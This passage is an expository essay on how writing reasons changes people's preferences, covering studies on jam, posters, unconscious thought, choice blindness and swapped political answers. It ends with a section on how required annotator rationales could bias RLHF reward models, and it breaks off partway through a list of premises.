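| Framing problems | None stated | Requested together with the choice | No, but the wording should not matter | Framing effects no weaker |
| Toxic bugs | A stranger who had to reproduce the estimate | Possible after any estimate | Yes, with feedback | No change in accuracy |

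These tasks differ in other ways too, so comparing them can suggest explanations but can't test them.

A preference can change without an audience, as it did for the students who tasted jam and gave their reasons in private, but an audience can affect the direction of the change. Simonson's students were about equally likely to choose the $1.90 beer, offered alongside its decoy, whether or not they might have to defend their choice (44% and 42%), apparently because they expected classmates to respect the better beer. *Do the Right Thing*, which simulated a meeting with staff from several advertising agencies, found that accountability can lead people to stress information acceptable to those they answer to, which isn't always the most accurate. By contrast, the stranger in the toxicity experiments needed clear instructions and had no opinion for participants to cater to.

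Simonson and Nowlis (2000), in *The role of explanations and need for uniqueness in consumer decision making*, found that explaining a decision makes people with a strong wish to be different choose less conventional options. Their explanation is that these people start to choose between reasons instead of products, and prefer unusual reasons. Expecting others to evaluate the decision reduces this tendency.

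Timing may explain some of the null results. Tetlock told Beck that accountability helps when people expect it before deciding, respect the audience and don't know its views. In the framing study, students could choose immediately and then write a sentence supporting their choice. Participants in the toxicity experiments knew they might be asked to justify an estimate, but they were asked only after making it, and on fewer than one trial in ten.

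When a task has a correct answer and people get feedback, they have a reason to ignore what is easy to defend. Participants who judged the bugs were paid for accuracy, so a plausible but inaccurate method would have cost them money. By contrast, nobody could tell Simonson's students that they had chosen the wrong beer. But a correct answer alone is not enough to stop people from favoring what is easy to defend. Connolly and colleagues found the decoy effect in a prediction task as well, and students who gave reasons for their judgments of analogies became worse at telling good ones from superficial ones. Regular feedback may matter more, because it lets people discover that a reason that sounds convincing has led them to a poor judgment.

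## Whether a preference changed by giving reasons is worse

People who choose a jam or a poster get no feedback on whether they have liked the right one. Researchers who claim that giving reasons did harm therefore have to compare the new preference with some standard. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Giving reasons changed the person's preference.
2. The new preference lies further from a certain standard than the old one would have.
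3. That standard marks what is good for the person.
4. Therefore, giving reasons made the preference worse.

The poster experiment supports the first premise fairly well. The second can be tested by measurement, though small samples make the results imprecise. The main dispute is over the third. Wilson and colleagues grant that a changed attitude need not be harmful, and that someone could even call it better informed and less impulsive. To show harm, they and other researchers have used four standards: agreement with experts, later satisfaction, stability over time, and how well the preference predicts what the person does. The choice of standard also matters in practice, for example when an annotator changes a verdict while writing a rationale and a developer has to decide which label to train on.

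### Agreement with experts

Expert opinion can mislead because tastes differ. To some people, coriander leaves taste of soap. If food critics rank a salsa full of coriander first, someone who tastes soap would be worse off for coming to agree with them. Wilson and colleagues make the same concession about jam, writing that if people are happy with the brand they prefer, "we have no grounds for criticizing these choices."

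Disagreement with the experts is harder to dismiss when it appears across a whole group. Students who tasted the jams without giving reasons agreed with the experts quite well, so their tastes were fairly similar. Writing down reasons may have added errors to the other students' ratings. It may also have helped each of them discover a taste of their own, which would lower agreement with the experts without doing any harm. In that case, their ratings should have predicted which jam each of them would enjoy at breakfast for the next month better than ratings made without reasons. The experiment didn't test this.

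The student evaluations in the course experiment were a more suitable standard, because they say something about how satisfied similar people had been.

Giving reasons can also worsen judgments that can be checked against a clear standard. Wilson and Dunn (2004), in *Self-Knowledge*, cite a study by Halberstadt and Levine (1999) in which sports fans who analysed their reasons predicted the results of basketball games less accurately. But a prediction is not a preference, since a fan can expect one team to win and want the other to. The study makes it more plausible that giving reasons added errors to the jam ratings, but does not show that it did.

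### Later satisfaction

Judging a choice by how satisfied the person is with it later doesn't depend on anyone else's taste. Defenders of careful thought had also chosen this standard. The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann argued in 1977 that people should always decide analytically, and that those who don't are the most likely to regret their decisions. But in the poster experiment, people who gave reasons for their preferences were later less satisfied with their choice than people who didn't.

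The loss of satisfaction was concentrated among women who had taken few art courses. Their average combined satisfaction score, where zero is the average for all participants, was −0.54 if they gave reasons and 0.21 if they were in the control group. Among women who had taken more art courses, the scores were −0.02 and 0.14. The difference between these two gaps was not significant by itself (p = 0.14).

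A satisfaction score depends on when researchers collect it. A student who chooses a hard statistics course over an easy film course may be miserable three weeks later and grateful ten years later. In the poster experiment, researchers telephoned participants after about 25 days, which is probably long enough for a poster but would be too short for many decisions.

People also adjust to what they have. Someone who rents the worse of two flats may grow fond of it and report as much satisfaction as someone who chose well. Satisfaction can also fall without a bad choice. Writing about posters may teach a woman to look for faults, so that she enjoys every poster less, even the one she would have chosen anyway. This would explain why women who gave reasons and still took an art poster were less satisfied than women in the control group who took one. It would mean that giving reasons reduced their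 enjoyment, but not that it made them prefer the wrong poster.

### Stability over time

Stability matters most when people have to live with their choice. If a woman prefers the cat poster on the day she buys it but prefers the Monet from then on, she has bought the wrong poster. Wilson and colleagues expect preferences formed by analysing reasons to be unstable in this way. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis found that people who looked for clear reasons gave less consistent ratings, which fits this expectation.

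But a preference can be stable without being good. Someone may buy the cheapest wine every week and never enjoy it. A fear of dogs that began with one bite can last for decades. Preferences can also change for the better. A listener who finds a string quartet dull at first may love it after ten hearings, though her preference would fail a test of stability.

The standard is more useful for detecting random error. If someone rates the same painting differently from one hour to the next, and she has learned nothing in between, at least one of the ratings is a poor guide to how much she likes it, though the difference doesn't show which one.

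### Prediction of the person's own behaviour

The longest line of research compares what people say they like with what they later do. Wilson, Dunn, Kraft and Lisle reviewed this research in 1989. In these experiments, some participants analysed their reasons before reporting an attitude and others did not, and the researchers measured how closely the reported attitudes matched later behaviour. In one experiment, people rated a set of puzzles, and the researchers recorded how long they then played with each. Analysing reasons weakened the correlation between attitudes and behaviour, whereas it should have strengthened it if it helped people find out what they really liked.

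The effect also appeared in a study of romantic relationships that Barry Schwartz describes in *The Paradox of Choice*. Some students explained why their relationship was the way it was, and others did not. Attitudes reported without this analysis better predicted whether the couple would still be together months later. Students who expressed positive feelings after giving reasons were not necessarily still in the relationship after six months. Wilson and LaFleur (1995), cited by Wilson and Dunn, later found that analysing reasons also made people worse at predicting their own behaviour.

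Whether people's choices match a preference changed by giving reasons depends on how soon they act. In the poster experiment, people chose a poster within minutes of rating all five, and their choices matched their ratings about equally well whether or not they had given reasons, with an average correlation of 0.60 across both groups. Wilson and colleagues expect a mismatch mainly when people act later, once their usual way of judging has returned.

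A correlation also leaves out some kinds of error. Suppose that the attitudes of a control group correlate 0.6 with their behaviour. If giving reasons made everyone rate a puzzle two points too high, the correlation would still be 0.6, although every rating would be wrong. If it moved people's ratings up or down at random, with as much spread as the original ratings had, the correlation would fall to

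0.6/√2 ≈ 0.42

even though the average rating had not changed. A weaker correlation shows that people's attitudes have become less informative about what each of them will do. It doesn't show that giving reasons pushed them towards the wrong option.

A more basic problem with this standard is that people don't always do what is good for them. Suppose a smoker says she would like a cigarette. When asked why, she thinks about the cost and her cough, and decides she would rather not have one. If she smokes that evening anyway, her first answer was the better prediction, but few people would call it the better guide to her interests.

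Behaviour may also match an attitude only because people are trying to be consistent. Several studies suggest that attitudes predict behaviour better when people attend to how they feel without asking why. Wilson and Dunn describe an alternative explanation by Silvia and Gendolla (2001), who argue that self-awareness gives people a stronger motive to act on the attitude they have reported. Attitudes could then predict behaviour better without people knowing their feelings any better.

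Researchers have found harm by all four standards, which is more persuasive than finding it by only one, but the results are not independent. A new preference that fades within weeks will be unstable, predict later behaviour badly, and perhaps leave people with something they no longer want. Three of the four results may therefore have the same explanation, that the change is temporary. The jam experiment is different because students rated the jams straight after giving their reasons.

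### Preferences that survive examination

Many philosophers use a different standard, which would often favour the preference a person has after thinking it over. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt argues that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly calls to mind all the relevant facts. Someone who fears dogs because one bit her as a child might lose the fear after taking in how rarely dogs bite. If so, the fear was irrational by Brandt's standard, however long it had lasted.

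Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what a fully informed version of that person, who makes no mistakes in reasoning, would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids. Lonnie's craving is therefore a poor guide to what is good for him, even though it predicts what he will order.

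On either account, a first reaction has no special authority. It may come from a passing mood, familiarity or some accident that the person would find irrelevant. For example, people tend to prefer the letters in their own names, usually without realising why. Wilson and Dunn report that this preference disappears when people consider their reasons for liking the letters, and it would be odd to describe that change as losing touch with what they truly value.

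Prejudice is a more serious case. Suppose a manager interviews two applicants and feels that one of them, who comes from an ethnic minority, "wouldn't fit in". When she has to write down her reasons, she finds that this applicant has the better record and no fault she can name, so she changes her mind. Her first preference might have looked better by the four standards. She has felt the same way for years, and her feeling would have predicted whom she hired. She might have been satisfied with the other applicant. If the experts are senior colleagues who share her prejudice, they would have agreed with her.

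Wilson and colleagues accept that some reactions deserve correction, and mention racial prejudice and anxiety about public speaking. They say that having people examine the reasons behind such feelings would help, even if the feelings changed only for a while. This approach requires someone to decide which reactions deserve correction.

The philosophers' view also fits how the change feels to the person. A woman who looks longer at a cartoon and notices that it is clever has learned something true about it. If she then ranks it higher, she can explain why and stands by her new ranking. Anyone who tells her that she was better off with her first impression owes her an explanation of why it was better not to notice that the cartoon was clever.

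### Why a short list of reasons is not full reflection

Brandt and Railton, however, require the person to consider all the relevant facts. A woman who writes half a page about a Monet has considered only a few, probably favoring those that are easy to put into words. Her judgment can then end up further from an informed one than her first impression was.

A list of reasons can cover more than a first impression and still be less accurate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fully informed woman would give the Monet 5 points for its atmosphere and take off 2 for its colours and 1 for its dull subject, for a total of +2. If her first impression takes in only the atmosphere, she arrives at +5, which is 3 points too high. If her list contains only the colours and the subject, she arrives at −3, which is 5 points too low and means she dislikes a painting she would like if she were fully informed.

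Railton's fully informed adviser would know how she will feel about the picture after a month on her wall, and would take into account that she is going to tire of the cat poster. Her later satisfaction is therefore evidence of what she would prefer if fully informed, even for philosophers who don't identify a person's good with satisfaction. The poster experiment suggests that writing half a page of reasons moved at least some of the women further from their informed preferences.

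The results for women with more art education fit this reply. Giving reasons hardly reduced their satisfaction, and their reasons for liking or disliking the art posters contradicted one another less than the other women's reasons did (p = 0.08). If explaining a preference were harmful in itself, it should have harmed these women about as much as the others. Explaining a preference seems to do less damage when people have better reasons available, though the evidence comes from only 35 women whose art education the researchers recorded.

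Listing reasons repeatedly does not seem to lead people to a balanced view. In another study by Wilson and Kraft, people who analysed their reasons on four occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who analysed them once. Those who did it four times may have listed the same easily stated reasons each time.

Other kinds of reflection have had better results. Wilson and Dunn review studies in which people wrote about upsetting experiences for 15 to 30 minutes on each of several days. The writing improved their health, academic performance and success at work. People benefited more if they used more words about causes and insight as the days went on. The studies concern coping with past events, so they don't show that long writing sessions improve preferences.

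An experiment by Schultheiss and Brunstein (1999) is closer to what Brandt had in mind. Before a task such as a competitive video game, some people listened to a detailed description of the situation and imagined how they would feel in it. The motives they then reported closely matched indirect measures of their motives. In the control group, the two were unrelated. A buyer might similarly learn more from imagining a poster on the wall at home than from writing down its good and bad points.

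Brandt's theory also faces an objection that the philosopher David Velleman raised in 1988: the same facts can move a person differently depending on how she represents them, for instance in words or in pictures. A woman who reads that a painting shows water lilies at dusk and a woman who pictures the painting may know the same thing but want the painting to different degrees. The theory needs a rule for which representation should count, and research on giving reasons suggests that the choice of rule could change the theory's verdict.

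None of this makes the first impression an informed preference, and the first impression may also leave out most of what matters. Wilson himself has defended a theory that a person can hold two attitudes to the same thing, one automatic and one deliberate. In this theory, each attitude guides different behaviour and neither is the true one. In one study he and Dunn describe, people were interviewed about their emotional health. Their deliberate opinion of themselves was related to how anxious they said they were, and their automatic opinion to how anxious they looked.

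If neither attitude is the true one, a woman's new preference isn't worse just because giving reasons replaced her original one. It matters more which preference will be active when she lives with the result. For a poster she will glance at every day without analysing it, that is probably the automatic one. But a manager's automatic preference shouldn't decide whom she hires, even if she will feel it every day, because the decision affects someone else.

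### Conscious thought and complex choices

A much broader claim is that conscious deliberation in general leads to poor choices when there is a lot to consider. The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues proposed that people choose better if they take in the information and then turn to something else while they think about the choice unconsciously. Participants in experiments on this idea usually didn't have to give reasons, so the claim could be false even if giving reasons does harm.

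In their best-known experiment, from 2006, people read about four imaginary cars. Each had 12 attributes, such as good mileage or poor legroom, which appeared one at a time. The best car had nine good attributes and the worst had three. Some people then thought about the cars for a few minutes without seeing the information again, while others solved anagrams. Newell and Shanks, in The MIT Press Reader, report that 60% of those who solved anagrams chose the best car, compared with 25% of those who deliberated. Guessing at random among the four cars would also have picked the best one 25% of the time.

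The researchers defined the best car by counting good attributes, which assumes that all attributes are equally important. Calvillo and Penaloza (2009), in *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious?*, explain the problem with a smaller example. Car A has cupholders and a sunroof but poor mileage, and Car B has good mileage but neither of the other features. Car A wins by two good attributes to one. Suppose, however, that a buyer rates the importance of mileage at 7, the sunroof at 3 and cupholders at 2. Adding the importance of each car's good attributes and subtracting that of its bad ones gives

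Car A: 3 + 2 − 7 = −2

Car B: 7 − 3 − 2 = +2

so this buyer should choose Car B, and the original scoring would count that as a mistake.

Later studies asked participants how important each attribute was to them. According to Newell and Shanks, most people chose the option that their own ratings favoured, whether they had deliberated, been distracted or chosen at once. This is a better standard than the experimenters' count, but people who rate the attributes after choosing may give more importance to whatever favours their choice, much as the students who chose between job offers did. All the groups would then seem to have chosen well.

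Thorsteinson and Withrow (2009), in *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?*, repeated the car experiment with 155 students and collected importance ratings after the choice. Distraction gave no significant advantage by either standard. The group allowed to take notes while reading about the cars chose the best car most often. The paper also describes two other experiments from 2009, one by Rey, Goldstein and Perruchet and one by Newell and colleagues. The table shows how often people chose the best option in each study.

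| Study | After deliberating | After distraction | Immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original car study (2006) | 25% | 60% | Not given here |
| Rey and colleagues | 50%, with the attributes in view | 63% | 80% |
| Newell and colleagues | 83% from memory, 78% with the attributes in view | 65% | Not given here |
| Calvillo and Penaloza, complex choice | 90% | 80% | Not tested |
| Thorsteinson and Withrow, cars | 49% from memory, 71% with notes | 57% | 53% |

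Each of these replications was small. In Thorsteinson and Withrow's experiment, distraction beat deliberating from memory by 8 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval from −15 to 31. That interval includes benefits large enough to be useful, but excludes the original 35 points. Calvillo and Penaloza had only 20 people in each group, but their design avoided the problem of weights because the best car was at least as good as the others on every attribute, so nobody had grounds to prefer another.

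Earlier meta-analyses had found average advantages for distraction of 0.25 and 0.40 standard deviations. But Thorsteinson and Withrow note that unpublished experiments had given distraction less support than published ones. If journals preferred positive results, those averages were probably too high.

In 2015, Mark Nieuwenstein, Hedderik van Rijn and colleagues published the large Dutch experiment mentioned earlier, which found no advantage for distraction. According to Scientific American's *Unconscious Thought Not So Smart after All*, they had 399 people, about ten times as many as in a typical study, choose between four cars or four apartments. They used the conditions that supporters of the theory had reported as most favourable, including the type of puzzle. The team also combined its result with 60 of the 81 experiments published before April 2014 and again found no significant advantage.

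Dijksterhuis objected that the meta-analysis would have reached a different conclusion if it had included all the experiments. This seems unlikely because, according to Scientific American, only one of the excluded experiments had reported an advantage for distraction.

Making people deliberate for a fixed time may also have put deliberation at a disadvantage. Payne, Samper and colleagues (2008) let some participants think for as long as they liked about which of four lotteries to enter. These participants did at least as well as the distracted group, and did better when the most valuable lottery was not the one they were most likely to win. The same concern applies to experiments on giving reasons, since half a page per poster may be more than the women would have chosen to write.

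Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, found little sign that slowing down does harm on problems with right answers. They gave 1,706 people problems that tend to cause errors in statistical reasoning. Compared with people who worked at their own pace, those who had to hurry clearly did worse, and those who had to think slowly did slightly better at most. Lawson and colleagues argue that extra thought helps mainly when someone knows the rule that solves the problem, since otherwise they may only apply a bad rule more carefully.

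These failures to replicate count against the claim about unconscious thought, but they provide little evidence about giving reasons, because silent deliberation doesn't require people to put a preference into words. Thorsteinson and Withrow compared the two in an experiment before their study of cars. They had 153 students read 15 facts about each of four apartments. For the next four minutes, one group listed reasons for liking and disliking each apartment, another thought silently, and a third did a distracting memory task. A fourth group rated the apartments immediately. On a nine-point scale, the students gave the best apartment an average of 7.0 and the worst 4.5, and the groups did not differ significantly.

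Thorsteinson and Withrow suggest that listing reasons did not make the students' preferences worse because the students had only read descriptions. Everything they knew about the apartments was already in words, so a list of reasons was less likely to leave out what mattered to them. Visitors to a real apartment also notice how it feels to stand in the rooms, which is harder to write down. Having people visit the apartments before giving reasons could test this explanation.

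## Explaining a choice after making it

Explaining a choice after making it can affect later choices, or the same choice if the person can still revise it. A woman who tells a friend why she chose a Monet poster may buy another Monet next year, or decide not to exchange the one she has. Similarly, an annotator who explains a verdict after giving it may judge the next pair differently.

This effect is hard to measure because people usually choose what they already like. In the classic experiments, people rate some paintings, choose between two of them and rate them all again. The rating of the chosen painting tends to rise and that of the rejected one tends to fall. Chen and Risen (2010) found the same pattern when people gave both ratings before choosing, so the choice could not have caused it. A single rating is imprecise, and the second rating and the choice both give more information about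 what the person liked all along. To measure the effect of choosing or explaining, experimenters have to randomly assign which option people believe they chose.

### Swapped faces

Experiments on choice blindness make this possible by secretly swapping the chosen option for the rejected one. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, did this with 40 people, mostly students, using a card trick:

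1. The experimenter holds up photographs of two women's faces for four seconds. A second card, showing the opposite face, is hidden behind each photograph.
2. She lays the cards face down, and the participant points to the face they find more attractive.
3. On a swapped trial, she slides the hidden card across to the participant and sweeps the real choice into her lap.
4. The participant picks up the card and explains why they preferred that face.
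5. The participant rates the face on the card from 1 to 10, then rates the other one.

Each person chose a face from each of 15 pairs and explained six choices, three of which the experimenter had swapped. They then chose from all 15 pairs again, without swaps or explanations, and finally rated every face on its own.

Participants noticed 11% of the swaps immediately and another 9% while rating the faces. When questioned at the end, they said they had sensed something odd about a further 13%. They did not detect the remaining two-thirds.

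| Measure | Choice not swapped | Choice swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of the face first chosen, first rating | 1.49 points | −0.35 points |
| Chose the same face the second time | 93.3% | 56.6% |
| Lead of the face first chosen, final rating | 1.2 points | 0.2 points |

These figures include the swaps that people noticed. When people missed a swap, they repeated their original choice only 43.8% of the time, compared with 82.5% when they noticed it. That comparison is less reliable, because someone with a weak preference is probably more likely both to miss a swap and to choose differently next time. In the final ratings, most of the change came from people liking the rejected face more, rather than liking the chosen one less.

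A swap also makes people look at the rejected face for longer, and familiarity alone can increase liking. In a second experiment, 20 people explained swapped and unswapped choices, while another 20 held the chosen or the rejected face for ten seconds, knowing which it was. Swapping lowered repeat choices from 83.3% to 61.6%. Holding the rejected face instead of the chosen one lowered them from 88.3% to 78.3%, which was not statistically significant. Familiarity may have contributed to the effect of swapping, although Johansson and colleagues conclude that it can't be the mechanism. The drop from swapping was only 12 percentage points larger than the drop from holding the rejected face, with a rough 95% interval from −9 to 32.

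Neither experiment isolates the effect of explaining, because participants explained both their swapped and unswapped choices. Johansson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of believing that one made a choice from the effect of also explaining it.

### Swapped political answers

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments that made that separation, with 140 and 232 people, at Lund University in Sweden. Participants marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 political statements, such as a proposal to return Swedish elementary schools to state control. The experimenter then went through four of the answers with them. The software had moved two of these to the opposite side of the scale, from agreement to disagreement or the reverse.

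Participants read each statement aloud and stated their answer. A randomly chosen half also had to explain why they held that view. Anyone who objected to an answer could press a button and correct it. Participants rated the statements again on paper a few minutes later and once more after about a week.

People accepted about half of the altered answers as their own. The table shows how far their later ratings moved towards the false answer on a 100 mm scale, calculated from the researchers' combined analysis of both experiments.

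| Altered answer | A few minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, only acknowledged | 19.6 mm | 10.5 mm |
| Accepted and explained | 30.3 mm | 20.2 mm |
| Corrected, only acknowledged | 3.0 mm | 1.5 mm |
| Corrected, explanation requested | 3.9 mm | 1.7 mm |

Among people who accepted the false answer, explaining it increased the shift by about 10 mm, and this difference remained after a week. The shift faded by about 10 mm whether or not people had explained the answer, so explaining doesn't seem to have slowed its decline. After a week, 41% of accepted false answers in the first experiment and 47% in the second were still on the opposite side of the scale from the original. For unaltered answers, the figures were 12% and 17%.

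The comparison leaves out people who corrected the altered answer, which weakens it. Those who had to explain corrected about 55% of altered answers and the others about 45%, though this difference was not significant in either experiment. Explaining may have helped people with firm opinions notice the change, leaving people in the comparison whose opinions were easier to change.

This could account for only part of the result. Out of 100 altered answers, people who only acknowledged them accepted about 55, with an average shift of 19.6 mm. Suppose that explaining led people to catch 10 more, and that those 10 would not have shifted at all. The average for the other 45 would be

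19.6 × 55/45 ≈ 24.0 mm

which is still well below 30.3. Selection of this kind would explain 4 of the 11 mm.

Across all altered answers, whether or not people accepted them, explaining made much less difference. The figures above imply an average shift of about 12 mm without an explanation and 16 mm with one, and neither experiment found a significant difference. Asking for reasons seems to have led some people back to their original opinion and moved others further from it.

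Explanations took from 36 to 255 seconds. Longer ones went with larger shifts among corrected answers, by about 4 mm for each standard deviation of time, but not among accepted answers. Strandberg and colleagues had the impression that some participants began arguing for the false answer before realising that it wasn't theirs. The time also includes making the correction, so a longer time may be a sign of uncertainty.

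Shifts in political opinion may last longer than shifts in taste. Strandberg and colleagues note that *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) found a short-term change in preferences for faces, but no effect a week later.

### Swaps that people notice but don't mention

People who don't object to a swap may still have noticed it, despite the term "choice blindness". *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports two computer experiments with 64 people and eight swaps per person. In the first, which used colour photographs, participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time and, after learning about the manipulation, correctly picked out 83% of those they had let pass. In the second, which used black-and-white faces, they picked out 29% of the swaps they had let pass. In both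 experiments, participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, were larger after swaps, even when they didn't object.

Ten people in the first experiment never objected to the wrong pictures. Nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the study, and eight said they had still given reasons for choosing them.

These results may not apply fully to the card trick, where nobody can blame a computer error or a wrong key. Eight swaps are also easier to notice than three. Some of the later identifications may have been guesses, since participants in the face experiment also picked out 9% of the pairs that had not been swapped. Even so, a smaller share of people are probably unaware of the swaps than the early studies suggested.

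Grassi and colleagues think shifts in preference after a swap probably come from people changing their minds, combined with fading memory. Someone who found two faces about equally attractive may see the other one, accept it, and later forget which she picked first. This wouldn't by itself explain why people who explained a false political answer shifted their views further than people who only acknowledged one, because both groups had the same opportunity to change their minds and forget.

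Explaining a position can change people's opinions even when they know it isn't theirs. Strandberg and colleagues describe an experiment by Janis and King (1954) in which people argued aloud for an assigned estimate, such as how many cinemas would still be open in three years. The speakers moved towards the estimate more than people who did not argue for it.

### Three explanations for the shift

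Psychologists have proposed three main ways in which an apparent choice could change a later preference.

| Explanation | What the person does | When it should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Self-perception | Sees what she apparently chose and infers that she likes it | With little thought, whatever her earlier opinion |
| Dissonance reduction | Feels uncomfortable at having acted against her opinion, and changes the opinion | Only if the choice conflicts with her earlier opinion, and with time to think |
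| Biased memory search | Recalls facts that support the choice and bases her opinion on them | Whatever her earlier opinion, but only with time to think |

Johansson and colleagues favour self-perception, mainly because an eye-tracking study had found that pupils did not widen after undetected swaps, and so had found no sign of discomfort. Grassi and colleagues did record wider pupils after unreported swaps, which weakens this argument.

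Albarracín and Wyer (2000), in *The Cognitive Impact of Past Behavior*, separated the explanations by inventing the past behaviour. Students saw flashes on a screen and pressed "yes" or "no" by intuition. The experimenters said the flashes contained hidden statements about university policies and that a computer could interpret each response as an unconscious vote. They then randomly told each student that he or she had voted for or against compulsory final exams in the student's major. No statement about such exams had appeared, so the students could not have had reasons for their vote.

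In the first experiment, 36 students with neutral opinions received this feedback. When they voted openly afterwards, 72% of those who had supposedly voted for the exams supported them, compared with 11% of the others. The second experiment had 96 students, with equal numbers who had opposed the exams, supported them or been neutral beforehand. In what they believed was a secret ballot, 45% of those who had supposedly voted for the exams supported them, compared with 9% of the others.

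The feedback had a similar effect whether students started with a strong opinion or none. If they had been reducing dissonance, it should have mattered most when it contradicted what they thought before. Students whose feedback contradicted their opinion also took longer to rate the consequences of the exams, though they should have been quicker if they had already been rationalising.

To test for biased memory search, the researchers played some students a distracting conversation while they answered. On a ten-point scale, the feedback moved attitudes by 2.8 points without the distraction and 1.2 with it (p < 0.07). In a third experiment with 64 students, the figures were 1.9 and −0.4, a significant difference. This suggests the shift requires some thought. But a biased search should also change what people believe about the exams' consequences, and in the third experiment these beliefs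 hardly changed.

The evidence for self-perception is stronger. In the second experiment, the feedback affected attitudes with or without distraction, even after the researchers accounted for beliefs about consequences. Students who had received feedback also reported their attitudes faster than the others, possibly because they could infer them directly from their vote. In the third experiment, however, distraction removed the direct effect of feedback on attitudes. This is hard to reconcile with self-perception theory, according to which the inference takes little thought.

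Other findings also complicate self-perception. In *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, people liked faces more after choosing them, even when they rated the faces after learning that their choices had been random. A random choice doesn't reveal what a person likes, so the change can't depend entirely on people still believing that it does. Memory may also contribute. After people accepted false answers in *Self-delivered misinformation*, 68% of their later memory reports had moved towards the false answer. A person who tries to repeat her earlier answer may therefore give the wrong one without having formed a new opinion.

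Nobody asked the students in the exam experiments to justify their vote, so those experiments concern what people do without prompting. Asking "Why did you choose this?" may produce the one-sided search that the students carried out only sometimes on their own. That would fit the Swedish results, where people's views shifted when they acknowledged an answer and shifted further when they explained it. Strandberg and colleagues also suggest that explaining a view aloud may act as a public commitment, and their experiments can't rule this out because participants spoke to an experimenter.

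### Which reasons people look for

The content of the reasons also affects how long a shift lasts. Albarracín and McNatt (2005), in *Maintenance and Decay of Past Behavior Influences*, gave 109 students the same false feedback about exams and measured their attitudes immediately, after one week and after two. Each time, half of the students also answered questions about the exams' good and bad consequences.

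The shift lasted among students who did not answer these questions. Those who had supposedly voted for the exams rated them 1.8 points higher than the others at the start and 2.2 points higher two weeks later. Among students who answered the questions, the gap shrank from 1.2 points to 0.3. In the final vote, 38% of the supposed supporters and 4% of the supposed opponents who had not answered the questions backed the exams. Among those who had answered them, the pattern reversed, with 8% of the supposed supporters and 44% of the supposed opponents backing the exams.

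In a second experiment, 52 people chose one of two pens to keep, then listed four good points of their pen, four bad points, or two of each. Those who listed only good points were happier with their pen than the other two groups combined (p < 0.01). Albarracín and McNatt had no group that listed nothing, so listing good points may have increased satisfaction, or listing bad points may have reduced it. Either way, the kind of points people listed affected their satisfaction, even though they had made a real choice and could look at the pen.

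### Reasons before and after a choice

A woman who has not yet chosen a poster has no choice to defend, so the reasons that come to mind most easily can pull her away from her first reaction. Once she has taken the Monet, the question "Why did you choose it?" implies that she likes it, and she will probably look for its good points. Relying on whatever reasons come to mind can then make her more committed to the Monet, much as people in the accountability experiment by Tetlock and colleagues defended political positions they had already stated.

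When people explain a choice after making it, they tend to become more committed to the option they appear to have chosen, even if they preferred another. If someone pressed the wrong key, or her choice was swapped for another, explaining it may strengthen the mistake. An experimenter could swap an annotator's verdict in the same way. The tendency is weaker when people can revise their choice and have to consider points on both sides. Some of the Swedish participants corrected the false answer while explaining it, and questions about good and bad consequences undid most of the shift in attitudes towards exams.

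## How required rationales could bias a reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that AI developers rely on people's preferences because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. Developers fit a reward model to the preferences and then train an AI model to score well on it, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If annotators have to write a rationale for each preference, and writing it changes some of their preferences, those changes can carry through the reward model into the AI model's answers.

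### From labels to rewards

Suppose a user asks, "How do I tell my grandmother I'm not coming for Christmas?" An AI model writes two responses. Response A gives numbered steps, and response B is a short paragraph in a gentle tone. An annotator reads both and marks the better one. This choice is the preference label, and the developer collects thousands of them on different questions.

The reward model takes a question and a response and produces a score, r. The Bradley-Terry formula, published in 1952, links the scores to the labels:

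P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Only the difference between the scores matters. If the scores are equal, annotators should choose A half the time. They should choose A 73% of the time if its score is one point higher, and 88% of the time if it is two points higher. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the actual labels as probable as possible. If annotators choose A in 60% of many similar comparisons, the best fit scores A higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4.

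The developer then trains the AI model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the same formula to the AI model itself.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) point out in *BA-DPO* that this procedure treats every label as a noisy but unbiased measurement of quality. A label does not record why the annotator gave it.

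### Why developers ask for rationales

One reason to require rationales is quality control. A rationale can reveal that an annotator misread the question or barely looked at the responses, which a label alone can't. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Annotators had to justify each preference in one or two sentences and explain each response's helpfulness score at greater length.

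Rationales also give a model more to learn from. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) split human rationales into separate points and trained reward models that write out their own reasons. They rewarded a model only if its verdict matched the human label, and rewarded it more if its reasons also matched the human ones. On two benchmarks, this beat training on verdicts alone by 3% and 7%. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that how closely a reward model's reasons match reference reasons helps predict how well later training turns out, beyond what its label accuracy predicts.

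Human rationales are expensive, so some developers have a machine write them for labels that already exist. In *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, Just, Jin and colleagues (2024) did this and needed as little as a third of the data that ordinary DPO needed. Rationales added afterwards can't have altered the labels, but they can still affect what the AI model learns. On one dataset, the responses of the model trained with rationales were, on average, less than a fifth as long as those of the model trained without them.

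### The argument and a worked example

The case that rationales written by annotators could bias a reward model has four premises:

1. Having to write a rationale shifts annotators' attribute weights towards easily stated attributes.
2. The shift goes in the same direction for most annotators.
3. The reward model learns the shifted preference.
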